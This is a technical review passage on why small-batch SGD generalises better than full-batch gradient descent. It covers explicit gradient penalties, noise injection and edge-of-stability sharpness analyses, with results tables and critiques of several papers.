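Part of the apparent cost of large batches comes from the choice of optimiser. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, the advantage in validation accuracy moved from SGD to Adam as the batch grew, for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The language-model results in *Is your batch size the problem?* are more striking. The paper reports the best validation perplexity at each batch size, after a search over step size and momentum:

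| Batch size | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30.76 | 28.77 |
| 256 | 33.08 | 28.20 |
| 1,024 | 65.94 | 29.36 |

Larger batches reduce sampling noise for both optimisers, but only SGD did badly. If the lost noise were the main problem, Adam should have done worse than it did. The more likely explanation is that SGD made too little progress with large batches.

Language models that train repeatedly on the same text behave more like the image classifiers. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that an intermediate batch size did best for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on a pool of one billion tokens. At B = 512 the gap between training and validation loss was wider and validation loss began to rise earlier, which the paper attributes to weaker regularisation by noise at large batch sizes. At B = 16 the model eventually reached a lower training loss than at B = 64 but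 a higher validation loss. This suggests that more noise does not always mean less overfitting, since a smaller batch also makes more updates per epoch. The best batch size on repeated text can be much smaller than the best one for a single pass.

*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for two-layer convolutional networks, large-batch Adam fits the noise in the data even with weight decay, while mini-batch Adam with suitable weight decay generalises well. The paper notes that some modern vision networks do well with large batches despite this prediction, and suggests that architecture and normalisation may explain why.

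### A full-batch run with about 80 steps

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, April 2026) reported a far larger gap than any of the tuned studies. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 85.52% test accuracy with SGD at B = 32 and 32.71% with full-batch descent. Johannsen takes this as evidence that randomness plays a critical role in training.

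The two runs were not comparable. Both lasted 80 epochs, which gave full-batch descent about 80 updates and SGD at B = 32 about 125,000. The full-batch run also had a smaller step size, 0.001 against 0.005. The step size times the number of steps was therefore 0.08 for the full-batch run and 625 for SGD, nearly 8,000 times as much. The full-batch run also used only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, to save computation.

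In Johannsen's comparison of optimisers on CIFAR-10, the full-batch network reached only 36.7% accuracy on its training images, so it had barely begun to learn. Its generalisation gap was the smallest in the comparison, at 3.95 percentage points against 14.48 for SGD at B = 32. The experiment therefore does not show that full-batch descent generalises poorly. Full-batch training matched SGD when Geiping and colleagues gave it many more steps and added explicit regularisation.

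Johannsen's other runs are more informative. They used the same network, with batches of 32 to 2,048 for 80 epochs. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, so a failure to fit the training images cannot explain why test accuracy fell from 85.52% at B = 32 to 83.27% at B = 2,048. But the run with the largest batch made only about 2,000 updates, and Johannsen set the step sizes by a rule and did not use ghost batches in the batch normalisation layers. Hoffer and colleagues also set the step size by a rule, but once they added ghost batches and enough steps, the gap at B = 4,096 disappeared.

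## Replacing the sampling noise

If full-batch gradient descent (GD) loses accuracy because it has no sampling noise, a substitute for the noise might recover that accuracy. Researchers have tried adding penalties to the training loss and adding artificial noise, and some versions of each can bring large-batch training up to the accuracy of small-batch training.

### A full-batch recipe that matches SGD

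Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128, a momentum of 0.9, an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and random crops and flips. The step size rose to 0.1 over the first five epochs and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. After 300 epochs, or 117,000 steps, validation accuracy was 95.70%.

They then switched to GD and changed the recipe in stages. Batch normalisation still used blocks of 128 images, as in ghost batch normalisation, but the blocks stayed the same throughout training, so normalisation added no randomness.

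| Recipe | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70 |
| GD with SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42 |
| GD, longer training and a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36 |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a penalty on blocks of 128 and twice the step size | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54 |
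| The same, with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68 |

With SGD's settings, GD took only 300 steps, and its training loss ended about 300 times as high as SGD's. Most of the 20-point gap in that row comes from GD failing to fit the training images.

For the longer run, the step size rose to 0.4 over 400 steps and then fell to about 0.1. The linear scaling rule would have given a step size of 39. Even at 0.4, training was unstable: the loss sometimes jumped suddenly and then recovered, and the final accuracy varied by more than a point between runs. Smaller step sizes made training more stable but too slow to catch up within 3,000 steps.

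Gradient clipping solved most of the problem. It shortened any full-batch gradient longer than 0.25 to 0.25 and kept its direction, which limits how far one gradient can move the weights. Other remedies from the literature on large batches did not help. Label smoothing gave 85.94% on average, with one run at about 70%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses the gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, gave 68.77% when applied to the full gradient, and its results varied widely.

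The clipped run had the same training loss as SGD but was 1.85 points less accurate. About 18 points of the original 20-point gap therefore came from poor optimisation, and only the rest reflects a difference in generalisation.

To remove it, Geiping and colleagues added the penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues had derived for shuffled SGD, which is η/4 times the squared length of the gradient on each block, averaged over the blocks. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly requires second derivatives, so they approximated it. For each block, they computed the gradient, moved the weights a short distance along it, computed the gradient again and divided the change in the gradient by the distance. This takes one extra gradient computation per block.

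At a step size of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the step size to 0.8 raised it further to 95.54% with the penalty, but lowered it slightly to 93.75% without. Geiping and colleagues treat the larger step size as an advantage that the penalty makes possible, but the penalty's coefficient is proportional to the step size η, so doubling the step size also doubled the penalty. The experiment therefore does not show whether the larger step or the stronger penalty helped.

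The recipe depends on all its parts. GD with the penalty reached 91.08% in a single run without clipping. With clipping and the penalty but only 300 steps, it reached 86.28%. Training for 6,000 steps gave no improvement over 3,000. A run of 40,000 steps at a step size of 0.08, again without clipping, reached 92.19%, though its penalty was also ten times weaker.

To test whether the penalty is simply a good regulariser that would help any method, Geiping and colleagues added it to SGD. Accuracy was 95.81%, compared with SGD's usual 95.70%, a difference within the variation between runs. So the penalty helps GD far more than it helps SGD, as one would expect if SGD already had something equivalent.

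### Other networks, fixed images and cost

The same settings worked for three larger networks. For VGG-16, whose gradients have a different scale, Geiping and colleagues raised the clipping threshold to 1. The last column shows results with the penalty applied to blocks of 32.

| Validation accuracy (%) | SGD | GD, clipped | GD, clipped and penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.65 | 92.55 | 96.06 |
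| ResNet-152 | 95.80 | 92.48 | 96.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.80 | 92.59 | 96.08 |
| VGG-16 | 94.42 | 92.55 | 93.91 |

The penalty adds about 3.5 points for the three larger networks, roughly twice what it adds for ResNet-18. GD ends up slightly ahead of SGD on these three and slightly behind on VGG-16.

These runs still had some randomness because the crops and flips changed at every step. Without augmentation, penalised GD reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD with its step size doubled. Geiping and colleagues did not retune GD for this test, so the 0.9-point gap between it and the better SGD run may not be a real disadvantage.

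They also generated ten random versions of each training image before training and kept them fixed. GD on these 500,000 images reached 95.11% in a single run, and SGD that used one of the ten versions per epoch reached 95.20%. After initialisation, the only randomness in GD was rounding error in the graphics processors. Two evaluations of the same full-batch gradient differed by less than a millionth of its length, while the gradients of two random batches of 128 differed by about 5%. Repeating the main experiments in a fully deterministic mode did not change the results.

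GD needs ten times as many passes through the data as SGD but takes 39 times fewer steps. The penalty also doubles the work in each pass, so GD computes about 20 times as many per-example gradients. On the enlarged dataset the factor is about 200. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical training. They wanted to find out whether GD can match SGD, however much computation it takes.

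### Drawing the batches differently

Geiping and colleagues also ran SGD with batches drawn with and without replacement, and both gave 95.70%. The results varied so little between runs that a difference of much more than 0.1 points would probably have shown up.

This counts against the view that SGD generalises better because its batches are disjoint. When batches are sampled with replacement, the steps share as much of the training set's error as GD's steps do, and on average, to order η², they lack the drift towards low gradient variance that shuffling produces. If disjoint batches caused the 1.85-point gap between clipped GD and SGD, sampling with replacement should have removed much of it.

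Random crops and flips weaken this test, however, because they give each image 162 possible versions. An image drawn twice in an epoch is therefore rarely the same input both times, which reduces the difference between the two schemes. Geiping and colleagues did not report the comparison without augmentation.

In a third variant, SGD used the same batches in the same order in every epoch and reached 95.25%. The small drop seems to come from batch normalisation, which benefits when the images batched together change between epochs. With group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, a fixed order gave 94.44% and reshuffling gave 94.55%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Small-batch training therefore keeps nearly all of its advantage when the batches are not random.

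The penalty copies the drift of shuffled SGD, but SGD with replacement scores equally well without that drift. The penalty's success therefore does not show that SGD works by the same mechanism. Independent noise may reach similar solutions another way, for example because fluctuations across a valley cause drift along it. Or the penalty may only be a good substitute for what SGD does.

### Not necessary, but not without effect

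Geiping and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not required for good generalisation, and that a theory which relies only on randomness probably misses the real cause. One working example is enough to support the first claim, but whether the second holds depends on the theory in question. The result is a serious problem for the idea that SGD needs random kicks to escape bad minima. It is much less of a problem for Roberts's view that the noise is useful for its average effect on the optimisation path, because the penalty restores that effect.

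The explicit penalty also only loosely matches SGD's implicit one. The formula gives the SGD baseline a coefficient of η/4 = 0.025 at its peak step size of 0.1. GD's peak step size was 0.8, so its explicit penalty was eight times as strong, and the derivation does not cover steps that large. In a brief search, Geiping and colleagues found that the formula's coefficient at GD's own step size worked best.

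Another objection is that the penalty depends on small blocks, since the term that measures disagreement between examples would vanish if the whole training set formed a single block. The method is deterministic and uses every example at every step, but it also uses information that an ordinary full-batch gradient does not contain. It therefore does not conflict with the lower bound of Amir, Carmon and colleagues, which covers only methods without that information.

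Sampling noise can still have an effect even though it is unnecessary. GD did worse than SGD in every recipe without a substitute for the noise. Li and colleagues gained about 14 points at a fixed step size by adding noise with SGD's covariance to GD. The effect also depends on whether training repeats the data. Vyas and colleagues found that small batches helped when training repeated the same text, but not in a single pass.

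Geiping and colleagues caution that GD near the limit of stability might behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing into large ones. A statistical model could then describe GD well even though GD is not random. They cannot determine from their experiments whether this happens or whether it affects accuracy.

The evidence also comes from a single small dataset. Novack and colleagues, who had seen promising results on CIFAR-10 disappear on CIFAR-100, object to relying on one small dataset and name Geiping and colleagues' paper among the examples.

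Novack and colleagues took the direction of each step from a batch of 5,120 images, but its length from the gradient of a random micro-batch within it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 92.16% accuracy, close to the 92.33% of small-batch SGD, and even a constant step length gave 92.10%. On CIFAR-100, the micro-batch lengths gave only 68.4% and the constant length 66.83%, compared with 71.21% for small batches and 66.17% for ordinary large ones. Anticorrelated noise had also done well on CIFAR-10, but the best of six settings on CIFAR-100 reached 67.54%.

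These failures cast some doubt on clipping, which also works by controlling step length and which Geiping and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10. The penalty has better support, because Novack and colleagues found that it recovers most of the lost accuracy on four datasets.

### Which penalties recover the lost accuracy

Novack and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with three alternatives. The gradient for a single example is the product of the Jacobian, which is how each of the network's outputs changes with each weight, and the output gradient, which is how the loss changes with each output. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the output gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. An image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence therefore has a gradient close to zero, while one it gets badly wrong has a large gradient.

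The alternatives change the second part:

- The Fisher penalty draws a label at random from the network's own predictions and uses that in place of the true label.
- The average Jacobian penalty gives every class and every example the same weight.
- The unit Jacobian penalty gives the classes random weights, drawn afresh for each micro-batch.

The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a ResNet-18 trained with batches of 5,120 and no penalty.

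| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches (B = 128) | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.9 | +3.3 |
| Gradient penalty | +2.0 | +3.8 | +10.1 | +2.4 |
| Fisher penalty | +1.8 | +4.7 | +12.5 | +3.4 |
| Average Jacobian penalty | +0.4 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| Unit Jacobian penalty | +0.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.7 |

The Fisher penalty matched or slightly exceeded small-batch training on three of the four datasets, while the Jacobian penalties fell well short on all four. The ranking was similar for a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. The gradient and Fisher penalties also kept their ranking on CIFAR-100 when training used momentum, weight decay and a falling step size.

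Novack and colleagues suggest that the weighting by the output gradient is what matters. It concentrates the penalty on examples the network gets wrong or is unsure about, whereas the Jacobian penalties restrict the network just as much on examples it has already learned. The Fisher penalty does not use the true labels, so a substitute for sampling noise can work without reproducing the gradients that SGD samples.

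The tuned penalty strengths do not follow the theory closely. If the penalty reproduced the effect of small-batch SGD, its coefficient should be a quarter of SGD's step size. For ResNet-18 this would be 0.025, but the tuned value was 0.01. For VGG-11 it would be 0.0375, but the tuned value was 0.5, about 13 times as large. Because the penalty needs this much tuning, it is acting partly as an ordinary regulariser.

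They also found that a substitute can work well without imitating SGD throughout training. In large-batch runs without a penalty, the average length of the micro-batch gradients rose sharply early on, then fell far below its level under small-batch SGD. The gradient and Fisher penalties suppressed the early rise, and runs that followed SGD's curve more closely usually generalised better. But on CIFAR-10, the runs that controlled the step length came close to SGD's accuracy without following its curve.

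### Noise from other distributions

The other way to replace sampling noise is with artificial noise. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, asked whether it matters that the noise comes from drawing a batch. They describe a step as a weighted sum of all N per-example gradients. SGD gives each of the B examples in the batch a weight of 1/B and the rest a weight of zero. Random weights from any other distribution with the same mean and covariance produce gradient noise that matches SGD's in mean and covariance but has a different distribution.

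This also means the noise takes little computation to generate. Multiplying each example's loss by its random weight and differentiating the total once gives the noisy gradient. Sampling Gaussian noise directly would require the full gradient covariance, which is far too large to compute at every step.

They tried several kinds of random weights:

- Gaussian weights, with the covariance that sampling with replacement would give.
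- Gaussian weights drawn independently for each example.
- Bernoulli weights, where each example enters the batch with probability B/N regardless of the others, so that the size of the batch varies.
- Sparse Gaussian weights, which are non-zero only for a random subset of the examples.

Gaussian weights are very different from those of a batch. With N = 50,000 and B = 100, their standard deviation is about 22 times their mean, so at each step about 48% of the images have a negative weight, and the update pushes towards a higher loss on them. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that all these kinds of noise generalised about as well as SGD. They tested a small convolutional network on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a VGG-11 on 25,000 SVHN images and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Gaussian noise also converged in fewer steps, although each step used the whole training set.

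Their theoretical support is weaker. They prove that, in linear regression on new examples, large batches with suitable random weights satisfy the same upper bound on test error as small-batch SGD. For a quadratic loss, the noise enters the model's weights linearly, so only its mean and covariance affect the average error. But noise does not improve generalisation on such problems, so the theorem cannot explain why any kind of noise helps a neural network.

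The covariance does seem to matter, although independence between examples was harmless. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave each network weight independent noise with the same variance as under SGD. Networks trained with this noise generalised much worse. The noise lacked the correlations between weights that arise when noise is a combination of per-example gradients.

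Wu and colleagues also added noise to large-batch training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Without it, accuracy was 76.38% with batches of 500, 72.78% with 2,000 and 59.16% with 5,000. Adding noise raised the last two figures to 76.83% and 76.46%. The 17-point drop at a batch size of 5,000 is far larger than the drops in tuned comparisons, probably because Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise but used one step size for every batch size. The experiment shows that noise can restore the accuracy of a badly tuned large-batch run, but not how much it would improve a well-tuned one.

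Geiping and colleagues found that injecting simple noise did not fix GD's poor accuracy. Additive noise lowered accuracy from the full-batch baseline of 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it to 79.25%. But the baseline had taken only 300 steps and had not fitted its training images. If the noisy runs were equally short, as the comparison implies, they could not show much about generalisation, because noise does not make up for missing steps.

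### SGD as a bootstrap

Lan and colleagues offer a reason why noise that depends on the data should do better than noise that does not. They see each mini-batch as a small resample of the training set, like those used in the bootstrap. This statistical method judges how much an estimate would change with a different sample by recomputing it on many resamples of the existing data and measuring the spread. At points in weight space where batch gradients disagree strongly, the weights probably depend on which examples happened to be in the training set, so drifting away from those points should reduce overfitting.

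They make this precise by replacing one training example with a new one and retraining. Let V be the average, over all such replacements, of the outer product of the resulting change in the weights with itself, so that for a single weight it is the average squared change. Under their assumptions, the generalisation gap is approximately

½ tr(HV),

where H is the Hessian at the end of training. A model overfits, on this account, when swapping one example moves its weights a long way in sharply curved directions. They then bound this quantity by a sum of two parts. One is the population's gradient covariance, accumulated along the training path. The other depends on how far the gradients of the particular examples that SGD used lie from the population mean. The covariance measured on the training set estimates the first part, and it becomes exact as the training set grows.

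The formula for the gap applies to fewer models than the paper suggests. Suppose a model with one weight w has the loss ½(w − z)² on an example z, the examples have variance 1, and training on N = 100 of them sets w to their mean. The true gap is 1/N, or 0.01. Replacing one example changes w by about 1/N, and the formula gives 1/N², or 0.0001. The proof drops a term containing the gradient on a single example, on the assumption that the average gradient over the training set is small. In this model the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients are not. The argument therefore needs a model that fits every example almost exactly, which many large networks do.

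Smith, Dherin and colleagues assumed shuffled batches when they derived the penalty that links gradient covariance to SGD's behaviour. Lan and colleagues state that SGD with replacement has an analogous penalty, but they do not derive one, and the corresponding term cancels on average when draws are independent.

Their experiment on two-weight loss surfaces tests the idea more directly. They ran each method for 200 steps from 100 starting points, with the same settings. The average test loss was 5.33 for SGD and at least 11 for both GD and GD with Gaussian noise that did not depend on the data. Such noise does not distinguish a minimum shared across the data from one created by an unlucky sample, whereas SGD's noise is larger where the sampled functions differ more.

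If SGD controls only the first part of the bound, penalising the second part should help further. In their small regression problem, the best test loss with both penalties was 14% lower than with the first alone. The second penalty is the squared distance between the gradient on the current example and the average gradient. For a randomly chosen example, this equals the first penalty on average, so the improvement may come from how the second penalty varies between steps rather than from controlling a separate source of overfitting. The second penalty also takes much less computation than the first. On Fashion-MNIST, training with a simplified version took about 2.2 times as long as plain SGD.

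## Stability and the flatness of the solutions found

Lan and colleagues trace overfitting partly to curvature. An older and simpler idea, based on curvature alone, is that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. On this view, SGD generalises better than GD because its noise makes training unstable in sharp regions, so it ends in flatter ones.

### Where full-batch descent becomes unstable

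On a quadratic loss, GD diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. At η = 0.01 the boundary is 200. With one weight and a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by 1 − 0.01 × 190 = −0.9, so 0.5% of the offset remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 210 the factor is −1.1, and the offset grows 117-fold over the same 50 steps.

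Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training pushes networks up to this boundary. When they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with GD, the sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, apart from a brief dip at the start. In a VGG network that followed gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They do not know why the sharpness rises, but the effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

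At η = 0.01, the sharpness of the small network reached 2/η = 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew until the training loss spiked about 215 steps later. But GD did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, a regime that Cohen and colleagues call the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately rose towards 300, so the larger step size must have been holding it down. Training is slow at step sizes small enough to avoid this regime. In one comparison it took 3,700 steps, against 1,000 at a larger step size.

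The loss ½u²v² forms a valley with curvature u² in the v direction, and it shows how GD can avoid diverging at the edge of stability. If u² exceeds 2/η, the oscillations in v grow, but larger oscillations also shrink u faster, until u² falls below 2/η and the oscillations die down. In a real network, training then raises the sharpness again.

### Batch sharpness

Each SGD step uses the loss on one batch, and the curvature of that loss varies from batch to batch. Suppose two examples have losses ½w² and (3/2)w², with curvatures 1 and 3. The full-batch loss has curvature 2, so GD is stable for η below 1. A single-example SGD step multiplies w by 1 − η or 1 − 3η with equal probability, so it multiplies the average of w² by 1 − 4η + 5η². This factor is below 1 only if η is below 0.8, so SGD becomes unstable at a smaller step size than GD.

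Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights across many SGD runs. For a quadratic loss on one weight, these equations give the stability condition

λ + V/λ < 2/η,

where λ is the full-batch curvature and V is the variance of the curvature between batches. In the example, λ = 2 and V = 1, so 2/η must exceed 2.5. For GD, V is zero and the usual limit returns.

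Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η when real networks train with SGD. They define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a batch, and E averages over batches at fixed weights. It measures how sharply each batch's loss curves along that batch's own gradient, and gives more weight to batches with long gradients. To second order, an SGD step changes the loss on its own batch by −η|g_B|² + (η²/2) g_Bᵀ H_B g_B. The average of this change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, a typical step overshoots so far that it raises the loss on its own batch.

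Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a squared-error loss and a constant step size η in each run. At every batch size, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the training loss continued to fall. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, which was always lower for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size, full-batch sharpness came close to its value under full-batch gradient descent.

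They also prove that the mini-batch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small correction, but the theorem cannot hold as generally as they state it. In the two-example loss, batch sharpness is 2.8, which exceeds 2/η for any η above 0.71, yet SGD is stable up to 0.8. The correction cannot explain this gap, because making both curvatures 100 times larger and η 100 times smaller leaves the comparison unchanged but makes the correction negligible. The evidence that batch sharpness marks the edge of stability is therefore mainly experimental.

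### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

SGD with a constant step size oscillates even on a very flat loss, because gradients from different batches differ near the minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish this noise-driven oscillation from curvature-driven oscillation, in which steps overshoot a valley until training jumps to a different region.

Some measurements give the same result at the limit of stability as in a flat region where gradient noise stops the loss from falling. One is the ratio E[g_Bᵀ H g_B] / |ḡ|², where g_B is the mini-batch gradient, ḡ the full-batch gradient and H the full-batch Hessian. With learning rate η, this ratio equals 2/η whenever the full-batch loss has stopped changing on average. In a flat region this happens because the full-batch gradient is small compared with the noise. Andreyev and Beneventano found the ratio near 2/η through most of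 training, even while the sharpness was still rising.

They therefore tested what drove the oscillation by changing the step size or batch size during training. If noise drives it, a larger step or a smaller batch makes the oscillation grow somewhat and then settle again. If curvature drives it, the loss spikes and batch sharpness then settles at the new 2/η. The loss spiked only when the change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new limit, so it could not have predicted the spikes.

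Reducing the step size or increasing the batch size let the sharpness rise again. After a cut in step size, however, the full-batch sharpness ended lower than in a run that used the small step size throughout. This suggests that the usual practice of lowering the step size late in training only partly undoes the earlier flattening.

### The gap between SGD and GD

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why noise lowers the sharpness. They extend a 2023 analysis by Damian and colleagues, who showed that oscillation along the sharpest direction pushes GD back towards flatter regions. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, one step changes them to

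x: −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ,
y: y + η(p − ½qx²),

where ζ is the sampling noise along that direction, with variance σ². The number p is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and q is the strength of the push towards flatter regions. The gap follows in three steps:

1. The sharpness stays constant on average only if x² averages 2p/q, whether or not there is noise.
2. At y = 0, a noiseless step would leave the size of x unchanged. Noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, so the oscillation would keep growing.
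3. To cancel this growth, y must be negative. The shrinkage per step, about 2η|y| · 2p/q, equals η²σ² when |y| = ηqσ²/(4p).

The sharpness under SGD therefore settles below 2/η by an amount proportional to σ², which is itself proportional to 1/B.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 under GD, 207.4 at B = 1,000 and 190.8 at B = 50. For a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 under GD and 131 at B = 50. In the fully connected network, the sharpness gap between GD and SGD shrank roughly as B^−1.27, compared with B^−1 in the theory. They tested only how the gap scales with batch size, because its absolute size is very sensitive to the measurement of p.

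Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no consistent power law. They measure the gap from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measure it from the sharpness GD reaches, which explains part of the disagreement. In the fully connected network above, the gap from 2/η would be 9.2 at B = 50 and −7.4 at B = 1,000, which no power law can fit. Andreyev and Beneventano also argue that the final level depends on the path training took, whereas the formula treats p and q as constants. The 1/B law is best read as an approximation for moderate noise around a given point in training.

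The two accounts also differ on whether noise in the gradient alone is enough to lower sharpness. In Liao and colleagues' derivation, sampling disturbs only the gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at B = 16 with GD plus three kinds of artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient, kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η. Independent noise on each network weight did not, whether its variance was the same for all weights or matched to SGD's. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) had reported that adding independent noise to large-batch training, with the noise scaled separately for each weight, consistently lowered the final sharpness, in some cases to about the level of small-batch training.

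Independent noise may be too weak along the sharpest direction, because it lacks the correlations between weights that concentrate sampling noise there. Liao and colleagues' formula would then predict only a small gap. A decisive test would add noise with SGD's full covariance but leave the curvature unchanged, and none of the three kinds of noise did that.

### How the noise relates to curvature

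In linear regression, an example's gradient is its residual (prediction error) times its input, and its contribution to the Hessian is its squared input. If the residuals are independent of the inputs, the noise variance in any direction equals the curvature in that direction times the residual variance. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves a version of this, up to constants, for a simplified model with noisy labels.

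Theorists often assume that a classifier's noise covariance is H/B, the Hessian of the loss divided by the batch size. Schmid and Murray note that this holds late in training if the model's predicted probabilities match those of the data. It can fail with noiseless targets, because at a minimum that fits every example the noise vanishes but the curvature may not. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, add that training labels are fixed, so an exact match would require the model to give every correct label a probability of 1. A classifier can do that only with infinitely large weights.

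Zhang and colleagues find that the noise covariance follows the average of the squared per-example Hessians. This is easiest to see near a minimum that fits every example, where an example's gradient is its Hessian times the weights' displacement from the minimum, so the covariance of the gradients contains the Hessian squared. They derive the relationship under weaker conditions by treating the difference between two similar examples as a small change in the weights.

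They found that, within single fully connected layers, the noise variance along a direction grows as a power of its curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared-error loss and higher for cross-entropy, and they proved it must lie between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds. A direction with ten times the curvature therefore has 10 to 100 times the noise variance. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds a positive relationship between gradient noise and curvature in diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise, and derives it without assuming a particular architecture.

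Sampling noise is strongest in the directions where it lowers sharpness most. It is weak in flat directions, which limits the random movement that, in Orvieto and colleagues' analysis, makes gradient descent with independent noise drift towards sharper minima.

### Momentum reverses its effect

For GD with momentum, the limit on sharpness rises from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that training settles there too. With β = 0.9, GD can therefore stay in regions nearly twice as sharp. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect for small batches. Batch sharpness settled at about 2(1 − β)/η, which for β = 0.9 is a tenth of the value without momentum. They average the curvature ratio over batches instead of dividing one average by another, so their values are not exactly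 comparable with those from 2024. In the two-example loss, their definition gives 2 instead of 2.8.

For a single weight, they derive the exact boundary

2/η = λ/(1 + β) + V/(λ(1 − β)).

Momentum shrinks the first term because successive overshoots partly cancel, and it enlarges the second because random variation accumulates in the running total. The table gives the highest stable curvature at η = 0.01, assuming the curvature of individual examples has a standard deviation ten times its mean, so that V = 100λ²/B.

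| Batch size | No momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 131 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 319 |
| Full batch | 200 | 380 |

In Andreyev and colleagues' experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the small-batch regime extended to about B = 16, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the small-batch and large-batch extremes. Raising the momentum β from 0.9 to 0.95 during a run at B = 16 made the loss spike, as did increasing the step size. At B = 4, SGD with η = 0.01 and no momentum reached about the same full-batch sharpness as SGD with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, which has the same effective step size. But the two runs ended at different weights. Andreyev and colleagues have no proof that batch sharpness governs stability when training uses momentum.

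### Noise and step size in the same condition

Both sides of the dispute over noise and step size can appeal to stability. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) describes an argument that large steps generalise better because instability early in training moves the weights into flatter regions. This argument does not depend on sampling noise. The one-weight stability condition, λ + V/λ < 2/η, depends on both the step size η and the noise, through V, which is inversely proportional to the batch size B.

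When V/λ is the larger term, the condition depends approximately on the noise scale η/B. In the table's example without momentum, the sharpness limit is 18 at B = 10 and η = 0.01, and doubling both B and η changes it only to 17. When λ is the larger term, only the step size matters, and doubling both at B = 10,000 cuts the limit from 198 to about 100. Reducing the batch size and increasing the step size are therefore interchangeable ways to force lower sharpness when batches are small, but not when they are large. The noise-dominated and curvature-dominated regimes of Smith and colleagues differ in the same way.

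In a model with many weights, curvature outside the sharpest direction matters too. For linear regression without momentum, Wang and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded exactly when the sum of

ηλᵢ / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ)

over all directions i is below 1, as long as every term is positive. Suppose the curvatures add up to 2,000 and the largest is 10. At B = 1, the step size must stay below about 0.001, which is 2 divided by the sum of the curvatures. GD can use steps of up to 0.2, which is 2 divided by the largest. Thousands of mildly curved directions can thus make small-batch training unstable even if no single direction is very sharp.

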